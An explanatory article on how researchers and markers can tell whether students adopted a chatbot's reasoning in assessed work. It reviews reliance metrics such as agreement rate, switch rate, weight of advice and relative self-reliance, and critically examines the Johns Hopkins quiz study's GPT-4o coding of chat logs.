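# Measuring Student Over-Reliance on AI Chatbots in Assessed Work: Adopted Versus Independent Reasoning

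## What counts as relying too much on a chatbot in assessed work?

Over-reliance on AI chatbots is a concern wherever students may use software such as ChatGPT, which produces text, code and worked solutions on request, for work that counts towards a mark. Teachers set such work to find out what a student knows or can do, and the mark does not measure this if the reasoning came from the chatbot. Such use is now common. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work, and that 12% had put its text directly into what they handed in.

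Suppose a physics quiz asks how fast a quantity called entropy rises in a room at 20 °C when 100 joules of heat flow into it every second, and the teacher lets students consult a chatbot. Two students ask it roughly the same questions, first how heat relates to entropy and then how to put in the numbers. It tells both to divide the heat by the temperature in kelvin, and both submit the correct answer, 100/293, or about 0.34 joules per kelvin per second. One student now understands why the temperature has to be in kelvin and could repeat the calculation for a freezer, while the other only copied the fraction.

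A marker who has both students' chats and answers can see what each student asked and when, what the chatbot replied, and whether the student's answer agrees with the reply. The marker cannot tell what either student knew before the first question, what they thought between messages, or whether they could do the work again the next day.

This case is partly based on two chats in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a quiz study at Johns Hopkins University. The students asked for the formula linking heat and entropy in nearly the same words and got the same correct formula. One answered 100/293, and the other answered 100/20, apparently leaving the temperature in Celsius. Here the answers showed that the students had used the formula differently, but answers often don't reveal this.

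*What the submission does not show* (Kontorovich and Wallach, 2026) compares 59 chatbot conversations with the solutions students handed in. The chats came from 23 first-year students in a linear algebra course at a teacher education college in Israel, whose teacher had set certain homework problems for them to solve with a chatbot. In 30 of the chats, the students mostly asked for explanations or put forward ideas of their own for checking, but 27 of those chats still ended in a submission that reproduced the chatbot's solution or changed it only slightly. The same was true of 16 of the 17 chats in which students mostly told the chatbot to solve the problem. One student, Hanna, asked about two unfamiliar terms and tested a conjecture before adopting the chatbot's proof, and none of that work is visible in her submission. The sample is small, and trainee mathematics teachers may care more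 about explanations than most undergraduates do. Still, the comparison suggests that a submission is a poor guide to how much reasoning the student did.

### The terms

Assessed work is any quiz, assignment or exam that a teacher marks as evidence of what a student knows or can do. The final answer is what the student submits for marking, such as a number, a proof or an essay. The chat log is the saved, time-stamped record of messages between the student and the chatbot. Process data are the edits, keystrokes, pastes and timings recorded on the student's own page as they work on the answer. Many teachers have only the chat log and the final answer.

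Reliance is the observable use of a chatbot's advice, whether or not the advice is right. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, the attitude that makes reliance more likely, and from dependence, which some questionnaires measure as a disposition that includes emotional attachment and loss of control.

Adoption is narrower. It means taking over some or all of the chatbot's reasoning or result in one's own answer. A student who solves a problem alone and then asks the chatbot to check it has used the chatbot, but if the check turns up nothing she has adopted nothing. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, draw a related line between how a student asks for help and what the student then does with the reply. Someone may ask a sharp, specific question and paste the response straight in,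 or ask a lazy one and rework what comes back. (Agreement between the answer and the chatbot doesn't establish adoption either, since the student may have got there separately.)

Researchers and teachers use "over-reliance" for three different complaints: that the student accepted wrong advice, let the chatbot do the thinking the teacher wanted to test, or cannot do the work later without it. Each complaint requires different evidence.

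### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting flawed recommendations without verifying them. This meaning comes from research on automated decision aids, where researchers worried that people would follow a machine's mistaken advice. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) applies it to students. Under-reliance is rejecting accurate recommendations, and appropriate reliance is accepting accurate ones and rejecting flawed ones.

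To apply the definition, a marker has to know whether the advice was right and whether the student took it. It also helps a great deal to know what the student would have answered before seeing the advice. Without that first answer, nobody can tell a student whom the chatbot misled from one who already had the same wrong idea. Experimenters can ask for a first answer before they show the advice. In a real quiz the student may not have one, as Zheng and colleagues point out, because students often go to the chatbot to find out how to begin.

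The definition also treats following the chatbot as appropriate whenever the chatbot is right, however little the student thought, so both of the entropy students in the invented example pass. The scheme that Zheng and colleagues built has a label for such cases, in which the chatbot was correct and relevant, the student followed it, and the answer was right. They checked whether students were simply pasting quiz questions into the chat and found that on average they were not, but this doesn't show what students did with the replies. As chatbots get better at course-level problems, there will also be fewer wrong replies that could reveal over-reliance.

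The definition is hard to apply to essays. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that earlier studies of over-reliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a right and a wrong option. Hossain and Nawmi note that academic writing has no right answer to use in judging whether a student's reliance is appropriate or excessive.

### Handing over the thinking that the task tests

Teachers usually have a different complaint, which applies even when the chatbot's answers are correct. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that much research on reliance examines what people should do when advice may be wrong, whereas correct help can also harm learners if they skip the practice. They call a request for the complete answer "answer offloading". In interviews for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*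 (2026), one student described bypassing the intermediate steps of a problem in this way, so that "there is less of my own logical thinking".

The idea of over-reliance builds on cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, such as a to-do list or a calculator. Psychologists do not treat offloading as a fault. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items, so moving one out makes space for another. Evidence on older tools is also reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

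Whether a student relies too much on a chatbot depends on which work they hand over. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, distinguish the mental load that is part of what is being learned from the load that is incidental to it. A student writing a history essay can ask a chatbot to check the grammar and keep working memory free for weighing evidence. A student who asks it to write an essay about the causes of the First World War skips the recall, the analysis and the building of an argument. In mathematics, Lodge and Loble treat asking for a different explanation of the quadratic formula as harmless and asking for the answer as harmful.

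How much reliance is too much depends on the task. A grammar check is harmless in a history essay but defeats the purpose of a French composition. People can also disagree about the limit for a given task. Lodge and Loble cite a 2025 study of 240 students in which those whose teachers showed them how to delegate lower-order writing tasks gained more in critical thinking than the control groups. But the delegated tasks included brainstorming, and many essay markers would say that finding something to argue is part of what they mark.

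Some reliance on a chatbot helps. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) starts from what educational psychologists call the assistance dilemma: students who get too little help stay stuck, while too much help replaces the activity that produces the learning. An older distinction separates instrumental help-seeking, where the learner wants enough help to carry on alone, from executive help-seeking, where the learner wants somebody else to do the job. Even a full solution can be instrumental help because, as Kontorovich and Wallach point out, novices learn well from studying worked examples if they explain the steps to themselves.

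Researchers disagree about how far the calculator precedent applies to chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as an open empirical question. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is more pessimistic, borrowing the term "cognitive surrender" from the researchers Shaw and Nave for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. On this view, a calculator does a narrow part of a problem and leaves its structure to the student, while a chatbot can do the whole problem. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, finds little empirical work on school-aged pupils and very little that follows them over time.

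To judge whether a student handed the tested thinking to a chatbot, a marker first needs a clear statement of what the task tests. The main evidence is then the chat log and process data, which record what the student asked for and what they did with the response. *Generative AI* (2026), the safety standards for classroom products from England's Department for Education, lists actions that software should detect: clicking a button to reveal a full solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills most of the answer. A computer can log all of these, but none is conclusive alone, since a student who reveals a full solution may then study it line by line. A log of these actions can also miss copying. Jin and colleagues count retyping the chatbot's code character by character as passive copying, which involves no pasting. Kontorovich and Wallach add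 that a prompt does not record the student's goal. A student may ask for an explanation of a term because they are confused, because the assignment tells them to, or because they want text to hand in.

### Being unable to do the work later without it

Evidence of over-reliance has to come from how well the student does on comparable work without a chatbot. Even detailed chat logs and final answers cannot provide it.

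Chen and colleagues found an example of such evidence in a proof-based mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave 153 students access to a chatbot and a homework-feedback tool, randomly assigning some to get access earlier than others. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the later group's. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. So homework improved with no detectable gain or loss in what students could do alone, and the result does not prove that the tools made anyone worse at proofs.

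A single student may do poorly unaided for reasons other than over-reliance, such as never having known the method or having slept badly. Researchers address this by comparing groups or accounting for earlier scores, but a teacher with one exam script can do neither very well. A good exam result also doesn't show that a student worked out an earlier answer herself, since she may have copied it on Monday and learned the method by Friday.

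So the three complaints can occur separately. Someone who knows fractions well may ask the chatbot for the answers out of boredom. He has handed over the thinking, but he has taken no wrong advice and will do fine without help. Someone else may work conscientiously through every hint and still be unable to start a problem alone a week later. But the complaints are connected. In an online experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 participants practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request, and then took a test without it. Feedback on what their requests meant for their own learning made them less likely to ask for complete answers and improved their results on the unaided test.

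### Why this is not AI detection or a misconduct case

Software for detecting AI-written text tries to identify where the wording came from. Even a perfect detector would not flag a student who put a chatbot's whole argument into her own words, but it would flag one who worked out the argument alone and asked the chatbot to polish his English. A short answer such as 100/293 has no style to detect. If the teacher has the chat log, it already shows that the student used a chatbot.

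Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has moved away from trying to detect students' use of generative AI. Its *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) puts redesigning assessment ahead of investing in detection, and Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025), an article presenting that guidance, describes such detection as "not viable".

Whether using a chatbot counts as misconduct depends on the rule in force. In the Israeli course, the teacher had told students to use a chatbot, so even those who pasted in its solution unchanged had broken no ban on using it, whether or not they had learned anything. A student who asks a chatbot to remind her of a definition during a closed exam has broken the rule, but may have handed over almost none of her reasoning. Rules also vary a good deal. In the UK survey, 37% of students agreed that their institution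 encourages them to use AI and 36% disagreed. Some students described anxiety about false accusations. Hossain and Nawmi object that current integrity frameworks put very different kinds of use into a single category of misconduct.

Even within one subject, what teachers accept varies by task. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, interviewed 16 computer science students and 6 instructors. The two groups disagreed about having a chatbot write an essay or solve a programming quiz, but largely agreed about using one to revise a draft, correct a quiz afterwards or look something up. The researchers also saw instructors moving from bans towards grading the record of use, including prompts and logs. This gives the marker more evidence, but students who know their teacher will read the chat may write it with the teacher in mind, a possibility that Kontorovich and Wallach could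 not rule out in their own data.

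## Why does agreeing with the chatbot not prove that a student relied on it?

A student whose answer matches the chatbot's may have adopted it or reached it independently. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have long faced the same ambiguity. In their experiments, a person makes a decision, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and can follow or ignore an AI system's recommendation. To see whether the advice made a difference, most experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice and again afterward. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, uses this design, known as the judge-advisor system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice and found that 20 collected a first answer.

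Suppose a student works through 20 multiple-choice questions in this way, with these results:

| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Final answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 9 |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | wrong | 1 |
| wrong | right | right | 3 |
| wrong | right | wrong (kept her own) | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong (took the chatbot's) | 1 |
| right | wrong | right | 3 |

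### Agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of questions on which the student's final answer matches the chatbot's advice. This student's final answer matches on 14 of 20 questions, so her rate is 70%. But on ten of those 14, she had chosen the same answer before she saw the chatbot's.

The gap between agreement and reliance can be much wider with real people. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a study in which 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans with advice from a simulated AI system. The system was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw its advice. Their final diagnoses agreed with the system's on 71% of the scans, but they changed a diagnosis to match the system's on only about 3%. Their agreement with it, corrected for chance, was no higher after the advice than before. Two judges with these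 accuracy rates would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

### Switch rate and weight of advice

The switch rate leaves out the questions on which the person already agreed with the advice. It is the number of times someone drops a first answer for the advised one, divided by the number of first answers that differed from the advice. The student disagreed with the chatbot ten times and switched four times, so her switch rate is 40%. Campagner and colleagues instead divide by all the recommendations given, which makes her rate 4 out of 20, or 20%.

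Researchers can calculate a switch rate without knowing the right answer, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out. In its experiment, participants decided whether to approve a budget, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. The assistant never recommended a decision, so the researchers counted a switch to rejection as following the assistant. The same approach might work for an essay question if the student took a position before opening the chat.

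For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If a student first estimates that a reaction takes 40 minutes, hears 60 from the chatbot and submits 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 minutes between her estimate and the chatbot's, a weight of 0.75. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a student who reacted to the same advice by going down from 40 to 25 would also score 0.75. Versions that keep the sign give her −0.75. The measure is of little use for multiple-choice questions, which usually have no halfway answer to move to.

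### Following right advice and overriding wrong advice

A switch can make an answer better or worse, so researchers have often reported how much of the right advice people followed and how much of the wrong advice they rejected. The student in the example ends up with the right answer on 12 of the 15 questions where the chatbot was right (80%) and on three of the five where it was wrong (60%). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such figures don't separate switching to the chatbot's answer from already agreeing with it. The student had already answered nine of the 12 questions correctly before seeing the advice, so those nine don't show whether she can recognise good advice.

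Their alternative is a pair of rates that use only the questions on which the first answer and the advice differed, one being right and the other wrong:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The student scores 3 out of 6 (50%) on accepting correction and 3 out of 4 (75%) on standing her ground, so she is better at the second. The older pair of figures suggested the opposite.

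Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who got plain advice followed it in only 30% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI system right, and they kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the system's verdict raised the first rate to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and barely changed the second. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the system was right only half the time, which is far from a chatbot's accuracy on first-year physics.

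### Judging by the outcome or by what could be expected

All of these right-and-wrong measures classify a student's decision to follow advice by whether the advice was correct. Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability* and think it is a poor standard. Suppose two students send a chatbot the same question and paste in whatever it returns. Because chatbots do not always give the same reply, one student gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. Outcome grading counts the first student's reliance as appropriate and the second's as excessive, although both did the same thing.

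Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following an AI system is appropriate only when the person could expect it to do better than they would. That expectation may rest on the system's past record, the details of the question, the recommendation itself, or an explanation the person can check. This is fairer to students who had good reason to trust an answer that turned out to be wrong. In one chat that Zheng and colleagues collected at Johns Hopkins, the chatbot gave both −617.00 and −618.67 as the result of the same division. A student who copied the first figure without checking it had a visible reason for doubt, while one who copied a mistake from a clean, plausible derivation may have had none.

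Strategy grading causes a problem in quizzes, however. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and they find it obvious that the person should follow the system when unsure. That rule is sensible for a doctor or a loan officer. But a teacher who applied it would have to approve of a weak student who gave the chatbot every question, even though the quiz was meant to reveal her weakness.

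Outcome grading has the same problem whenever the advice is good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment where the AI system was right on 75% of trials, participants overrode its right advice on 20.8% of all trials and its wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart only a little. By outcome grading, they acted appropriately on about 64% of trials, while someone who accepted all the advice unread would have done so on 75%. Both standards were designed to assess decisions, not to identify whose reasoning produced the answer.

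### Why reliance is undefined when the answers coincide

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the amount of reliance from the question of whether it was wise. They define reliance as a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr[final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own]

The vertical bar means "given that". Among the cases where the two recommendations differ, reliance is the share in which the person follows the AI system's. For the student this is 4 out of 10, the same as her switch rate.

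To judge whether 40% is too much or too little, we compare the student with an ideally rational person who has the same information. If the questions contained enough clues to tell when the chatbot was right, that person would follow it on six of the ten disagreements, so the student relies on it too little. But she could follow it at the ideal rate of 60% and still do badly. If she followed it on all four questions where it was wrong and only two where it was right, she would score 11 out of 20 instead of a possible 19. Guo and colleagues call the harm from following it on the wrong questions discrimination loss. They reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test and found that participants had followed the AI system somewhat too often, but that this did little harm and most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

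Campagner and colleagues criticize Guo's definition for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. The single number does leave it out, but the discrimination loss reflects cases where a person accepted wrong advice.

For a marker, the important part of the formula is the condition after the bar, which limits the measure to questions where the student's first answer differed from the chatbot's. On the ten questions where the two matched, her final answer can't show whether she followed the chatbot or kept her own answer. If all 20 first answers had matched, her reliance would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Schemmer and colleagues exclude matching cases from their rates for much the same reason.

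There is least to measure when a good student uses a good chatbot, because they rarely disagree. If each makes one mistake on a 20-question quiz, they differ on at most two questions, and a rate based on two questions is very unreliable. The chatbot may still have affected the student on the other 18, for instance by reassuring her when she was about to change a right answer. Campagner and colleagues try to capture this by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice, and counting a rise in confidence in a right answer as a benefit. Chat logs and final answers don't include these ratings.

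### When there was no first answer

Guo and colleagues assume that the person can make their own prediction about each case, as radiologists can. Students who open the chat to find out how to begin often cannot do this, so Zheng and colleagues left the first answer out of their scheme.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the judge-advisor design requires a clear separation between the person's contribution and the system's, which a long conversation does not provide. For example, a student may ask what entropy is, then which formula to use, then whether her attempt looks right. By the third message she has her own answer, but the chatbot's first two replies helped her reach it.

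In the 20-question example, if the table's first column, which holds the student's first answers, is removed, the nine questions she already had right look the same as the three on which the chatbot's answer corrected hers. The question on which she had already made the chatbot's mistake also looks the same as the one on which she gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Zheng and colleagues instead use a follow label, which records whether the student went along with the chatbot and cannot distinguish these cases.

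Asking every student for an answer before they use the chatbot would record their independent reasoning, but it would also change their behavior, since many would otherwise have gone straight to the chatbot. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, note that studies of AI advice generally differ in this way from how people use it. They instead infer reliance with a cognitive model, without asking for an independent answer first.

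### How much a match is worth

Without a first answer, a marker can still ask how likely the match would have been if the student had worked alone. Suppose the marker begins with even odds, thinking it as likely that she adopted the chatbot's answer as that she worked it out. Suppose too that a student who adopts always submits the chatbot's answer, and that one who works alone arrives at it as often as students without a chatbot do. Call that last share m. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

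probability of adoption after a match = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × m) = 1 ÷ (1 + m)

If 100 students in a group of 200 adopt the chatbot's answer and the other 100 work alone, a student picked at random has a 50% chance of being an adopter. If the chatbot's answer is right and 80% of unaided students get the question right, all 100 adopters and 80 of the others would match it, so a student whose answer matches has about a 56% chance of being an adopter. If the chatbot's answer is wrong and only 2% of unaided students would make the same mistake, only two of the others would match, and the chance rises to about 98%.

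Both results depend on the assumptions, though some matter more than others. Adopters do not always submit the chatbot's answer. The Johns Hopkins student who answered 100/20 had the right formula from the chatbot but still got the entropy question wrong. If adopters reached the chatbot's right answer only 80% of the time, the same rate as everyone else, a match on that answer would not help the marker identify adopters, and the probability of adoption would stay at 50%.

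The 98% figure depends on unaided students rarely making the same mistake. Fok and Weld observe that when there are 1,000 possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones, a person and an AI system will almost never give the same wrong answer by chance. Students' mistakes are not spread evenly. If the chatbot had failed to convert to kelvin, and 30% of unaided students make the same mistake, a match on that wrong answer would bring the probability that the student relied on the chatbot to only 77%.

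The calculation starts from even odds to keep the arithmetic simple. A marker who thinks that one student in ten adopts the chatbot's answer on such questions should put the probability of adoption at about 12% after the match on the right answer and about 85% after the match on the rare wrong one. The calculation also assumes that a student either adopted the answer completely or worked independently, so it doesn't cover a student who took a hint and did the rest.

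Adding up matches over a whole quiz can overstate the evidence of adoption if m is a class average. Suppose a student matches the chatbot on ten right answers, and adopted its answers on either all ten questions or none. With m at the class average of 0.8, the ten matches raise the marker's probability of adoption from 50% to about 90%. But a strong student who gets 98% of such questions right unaided will match a good chatbot on nearly all of them. With m at 0.98, the same ten matches raise the probability to only about 55%.

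## How is adoption judged from a chat log and a final answer?

Without the student's first answer or a reliable figure for how often unaided students reach the same result, a marker has to look for signs of adoption in the conversation. The student's questions may show how much she had worked out before asking, and her answer may contain a step that first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies. Zheng and colleagues turned this into a procedure and had a language model apply it to 315 chats from the Johns Hopkins quizzes.

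Their usage figures are out of date, because they collected the chats in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and students had little experience of it. In a March 2025 survey of almost 700 Irish students, which Kontorovich and Wallach cite, 91% reported using generative AI for mathematics. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, an account of a teaching experiment in Chile, describes the use of tools like ChatGPT as nearly universal among the students there. The procedure is less dated, because it requires only the question, the chat, the student's answer and its mark.

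### The quiz sessions

The students were taking introductory courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health, and belonged to a programme in which knowledgeable peers help groups learn. The groups met as usual for eight weeks. In weeks 9 to 11, the researchers replaced the human peers for the first 30 minutes of each session with a web page that combined a short quiz with a ChatGPT-4 chat window. The page recorded the messages, the answers and their times, and teaching assistants later marked the answers.

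The researchers assigned 216 students to use the chatbot, and 182 of them used it for at least one question. The researchers treated everything that a student and the chatbot wrote about one question as a single conversation. Students saw three questions on average, so there could have been roughly 650 conversations, but only 315 were available to analyse. The results therefore describe only about half of the questions, those on which students chose to use the chatbot. Students had little reason to ask about questions they could already answer, so the sample probably leans towards questions they found hard.

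*AI and College Student Learning* (Hao, 2025), by one of the researchers, describes what appears to be the wider experiment. It randomly assigned 660 students to no use, brief use or engaged use of ChatGPT on a quiz in late 2023. More than half of those who were supposed to use it did not, which Hao attributes to their trusting knowledgeable peers more. The 182 out of 216 in the quiz paper is a much higher share, so the two sources presumably count compliance differently. Among students who complied, brief use lowered quiz grades and engaged use raised them. A yes-or-no label for following the chatbot does not distinguish between these two groups.

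### Four yes-or-no codes

Each conversation receives four codes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

1. Was what the chatbot wrote factually correct?
2. Did it address what the student had asked?
3. Did the student follow it?
4. Was the student's final answer right?

Four yes-or-no codes allow 16 combinations. Zheng and colleagues count a factually wrong reply as irrelevant by definition, which rules out four combinations and leaves 12 scenarios. The entropy student who asked for the formula, got it and answered 100/293 is coded 1-1-1-1, which they call appropriate reliance.

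| Scenario | Chatbot correct | Relevant | Followed | Answer right | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | yes | yes | yes | yes | 65 (20.6%) |
| Failed application | yes | yes | yes | no | 66 (21.0%) |
| Independent success | yes | yes | no | yes | 35 (11.1%) |
| Inappropriate self-reliance | yes | yes | no | no | 46 (14.6%) |
| Semi-dependent | yes | no | yes | yes | 1 (0.3%) |
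| Inappropriate reliance | yes | no | yes | no | 1 (0.3%) |
| Self-corrected success | yes | no | no | yes | 6 (1.9%) |
| Unguided failure | yes | no | no | no | 39 (12.4%) |
| Serendipitous success | no | no | yes | yes | 17 (5.4%) |
| Inappropriate reliance | no | no | yes | no | 13 (4.1%) |
| Self-corrected success | no | no | no | yes | 9 (2.9%) |
| Total failure | no | no | no | no | 17 (5.4%) |

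"Correct" describes the chatbot's reply to the student's message, not to the quiz question. If a student asks what entropy is and gets a sound definition, the reply counts as correct and relevant even though it doesn't address the quiz problem. A failed application can therefore mean that the student had a correct definition but didn't know how to use it, rather than that the chatbot solved the problem and the student then misused the solution.

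The first two codes also treat a mixed conversation in opposite ways. One factual error or self-contradiction in the chat is enough to code the chatbot as incorrect, whereas one relevant reply is enough to code it as relevant. A chatbot that gives a student nine good replies and one with an arithmetic error is therefore coded as incorrect but relevant.

About 18% of the conversations contained a wrong reply. Another 15% contained correct replies that did not help, often for simple reasons. One student asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding limits in calculus, without pasting in the question, and the chatbot replied that it needed to see the problem. Another asked for a graph, which the ChatGPT-4 of the time could not draw. The student did not follow the chatbot in 45 of these 47 conversations, but there was usually nothing to follow.

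### How GPT-4o assigned the codes

The fourth code came from teaching assistants' marks. For the other three, human experts labelled 30 conversations by hand, then chose three to five of them as worked examples in the instructions for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one the students had used. GPT-4o used these examples to label new conversations in the same way, a method called few-shot prompting.

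GPT-4o had separate instructions for each code. For the follow label, it received the course's name and description, the quiz question, the whole chat and the student's answer. It had to reason to an initial label, reconsider that label in light of its reasoning, change it if necessary, and return the final label with a one-sentence justification. Zheng and colleagues compared its labels with the experts' on the hand-labelled conversations they had not used as examples (at most 27) and found agreement above 85%. They then used it to label the rest.

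There is little reason to expect much from the self-review step used by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4o reconsidered its own verdict within a single reply, without a list of known mistakes to look for. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o labelled over 3,000 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, discussed how projects were doing. It did well on the researchers' test set, but when one of them checked 60 of its positive labels for each of six categories, between 8% and 54% were false, depending on the category. A second round of review improved the results, in some categories by a lot, but that review was a separate request to the model and included a description of the mistakes the human checker had found.

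### What counts as following

Zheng and colleagues describe the follow label in the main text as recording whether the student follows the chatbot's suggested solution path. The working rule, in the appendix's instructions to GPT-4o, is broader.

A student follows the chatbot if it gave a concrete answer to the quiz question and the student used it, or if its replies contributed to the thinking behind the student's answer. The contribution can be a single component of the solution, so a student who takes one formula from the chat and does everything else alone gets the same label as one who copies a complete solution. A student does not follow the chatbot if it gave a concrete answer and the student's answer is different, or if it only answered related questions and the student didn't use that knowledge.

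A "yes" therefore means that the chatbot contributed something. That is enough for adoption, but the label can't separate a hint from a takeover. Kontorovich and Wallach used four levels when they compared their 59 chats with the submitted solutions:

- copy-paste, where the student submitted the chatbot's response unchanged (14 submissions)
- minor revisions, such as rephrasing or trimming (39)
- major revisions, where the mathematics differed (2)
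- abandonment, where the student put the response aside (4)

A student named Shai, for instance, had to find two non-zero matrices (grids of numbers) whose product is zero. He kept one of the chatbot's two matrices and replaced three numbers in the other, which Kontorovich and Wallach count as a minor revision. Under the Johns Hopkins rule, he would count as having followed the chatbot.

Two people separately coded part of the Israeli data and agreed on 85% of these judgements. Their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.70. The four levels are easier to defend than the follow label partly because they measure only how close the submission is to the chatbot's text, and the coders can see both. They don't measure where the student's ideas came from.

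The follow label does involve such a claim, and the instructions to GPT-4o define it in several ways that are not equivalent. In different places, the test is whether the student got the idea for the answer from the chatbot, used the chatbot's contribution, or agreed with it. Suppose a student works out 100/293 on paper, then asks the chatbot for the formula to check her answer, and finds that it matches. She agrees with the chatbot but did not get her answer from it. If she had written "I get 100/293, is that right?", the labeller could see that she had already worked out an answer. But if she only asks for the formula, her chat is identical to that of a student who had no idea how to begin.

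Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their instructions to GPT-4o that it is "hard to identify whether students follow GPT's idea without students' thinking process", and ask it to do its best with whatever signals it can find. They are also inconsistent about students who use the chatbot's method but reach a different answer, and one of their two printed examples of the scheme is such a case.

Judging adoption involves guesswork, most clearly in the 100 conversations where the chatbot was correct and relevant and the student's answer was right. GPT-4o labelled 65 of them as followed, which counted as appropriate reliance, and 35 as not followed, which counted as independent success. If the chatbot had given the full answer, the student's answer agreed with it in both groups, so only other signals in the chat could tell them apart. If it had given a definition or a formula, GPT-4o had to decide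 whether the student had needed it. The labels contain no information about the student's prior knowledge beyond what the student typed.

### What the labels showed

Students followed the chatbot in 163 of the 315 conversations, or 52%. The two most common scenarios were failed application (66 conversations), where students followed good advice but got a wrong answer, and appropriate reliance (65), where they followed good advice and got a right one. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that students struggled to apply what the chatbot told them, especially in a 30-minute session with an unfamiliar tool. Some of the failed applications may also come from the scheme, because a correct reply to a narrow question can leave most of the problem unsolved.

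The next most common scenario was inappropriate self-reliance, in which the student ignored correct and relevant advice and got the question wrong. This happened in 46 conversations, compared with 13 in which a student followed wrong advice and got the question wrong. Zheng and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this that students did not over-rely on the chatbot and were thinking critically about the problems.

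The comparison is weak because students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The chatbot was correct and relevant in 212 conversations and wrong in 56. Students ignored good advice and failed in 22% of the first group, and followed bad advice and failed in 23% of the second, so the two mistakes occurred at about the same rate. The comparison also cannot show that students thought critically in the 65 cases of appropriate reliance, because it covers only the acceptance of wrong advice.

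The researchers also followed individual students from one question to the next. Of the 182, 87 (48%) used the chatbot for a single question and then stopped. Two-thirds of these 87 got that question wrong, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a bad first experience may have put them off. That is possible, but teaching assistants marked the quizzes, so students may not have known they were wrong when they moved on. The researchers also suggest that students may have trusted their human peers more, or that some may have known enough to answer the remaining questions alone.

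They also report that bad patterns tended to persist, with some students stuck in "negative loops", but the numbers are too small to support this. For example, three students went from one failed application to another. If no student had more than three conversations, then 57 students had exactly two, and we would expect about 2.5 of those 57 to have two failed applications in a row even if the two outcomes were independent.

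### Predicting who followed

Zheng and colleagues then tried to predict the follow label from features of the conversations. The behavioural features included the length of the exchange (three minutes on average), the time between the chatbot's last message and the student's answer (two minutes), how hard the messages were to read, and what kind of question the student asked. They also included the similarity between the student's message and the quiz question, measured with software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. The average similarity was 0.50, where 1 would mean identical texts. The remaining features came from a numerical summary of the whole conversation's text.

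They trained five standard kinds of prediction model on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. Always guessing "followed" would have been right about 52% of the time. Three combinations of model and features tied for the best accuracy, 77.8%.

An accuracy of 0.778 means 49 correct predictions out of 63, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 66% to 87%. Accuracy on new students is probably towards the lower end, because 0.778 is the highest of 15 results on the same 63 conversations. The researchers also split the data by conversation rather than by student, so one student's chats could be in both the training and the test data. The models seem to have learned a real pattern in the labels, but a teacher could hardly use it to judge a single student.

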